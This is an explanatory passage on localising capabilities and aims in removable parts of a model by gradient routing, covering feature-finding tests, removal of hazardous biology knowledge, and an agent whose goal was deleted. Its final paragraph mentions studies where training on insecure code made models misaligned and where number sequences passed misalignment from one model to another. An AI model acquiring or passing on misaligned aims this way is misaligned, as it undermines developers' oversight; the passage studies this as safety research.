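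The researchers know which vector each neuron writes, so they could also test the methods people use to find features in ordinary models. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and gave both the correct number of features. Neither method recovered the features accurately, even though the model was built to have clear ones. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true vector and the nearest vector found was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

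As with the features of a sparse autoencoder, someone would still have to sort these neurons into grammar, facts and aims.

### What can have a place in advance

Routing requires a label for each piece of text, or at least for a good sample. It works well for topics and languages because a classifier can usually identify them from the text, and for repeated passages because software can match the copies. The experiment with "California" suggests that routing can also work for single words, although the routed coordinate also came to represent other states.

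Removing one topic can still damage knowledge of related ones. After REX removed hazardous biology, the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Biology and health make up only 15% of its questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Roland and colleagues accept that any method may be unable to separate two capabilities that overlap substantially.

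Grammar is harder to assign to a removable part because every sentence uses it. A developer can label Spanish text and remove Spanish, but all normal English text uses English grammar, so the rest of the model can't be trained on English without it. Labelling individual words doesn't solve this. In "The keys are waiting in Paris", predicting "Paris" requires knowledge of both the city and the grammar that lets a noun follow "in". The gradient for that word combines the two, and routing sends all of it to one place. Roland and colleagues also tested an older design, DEMix, which gives each subject its own module without a large shared one. It performed poorly when some subjects had little text, because each module had to learn basic language for itself. Grammar is therefore more likely to stay in the shared weights, where it is useful to every module but can't be deleted separately.

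Training can put an agent's aims in a removable part of the model if those aims can be observed. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid to walk to two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. They routed the training for each behaviour to a different module, and deleting the ghost module made the agent head for diamonds. The method worked with labels for only 1% of the training data.

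Training text rarely shows which aim it will teach a language model. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code had a different effect when the user had asked for insecure code, so a label based on the code alone would not be enough. A developer could base the label on the user's request as well, but only after learning that the request matters. A classifier would have found nothing to label in the number sequences that passed misalignment from one model to another.
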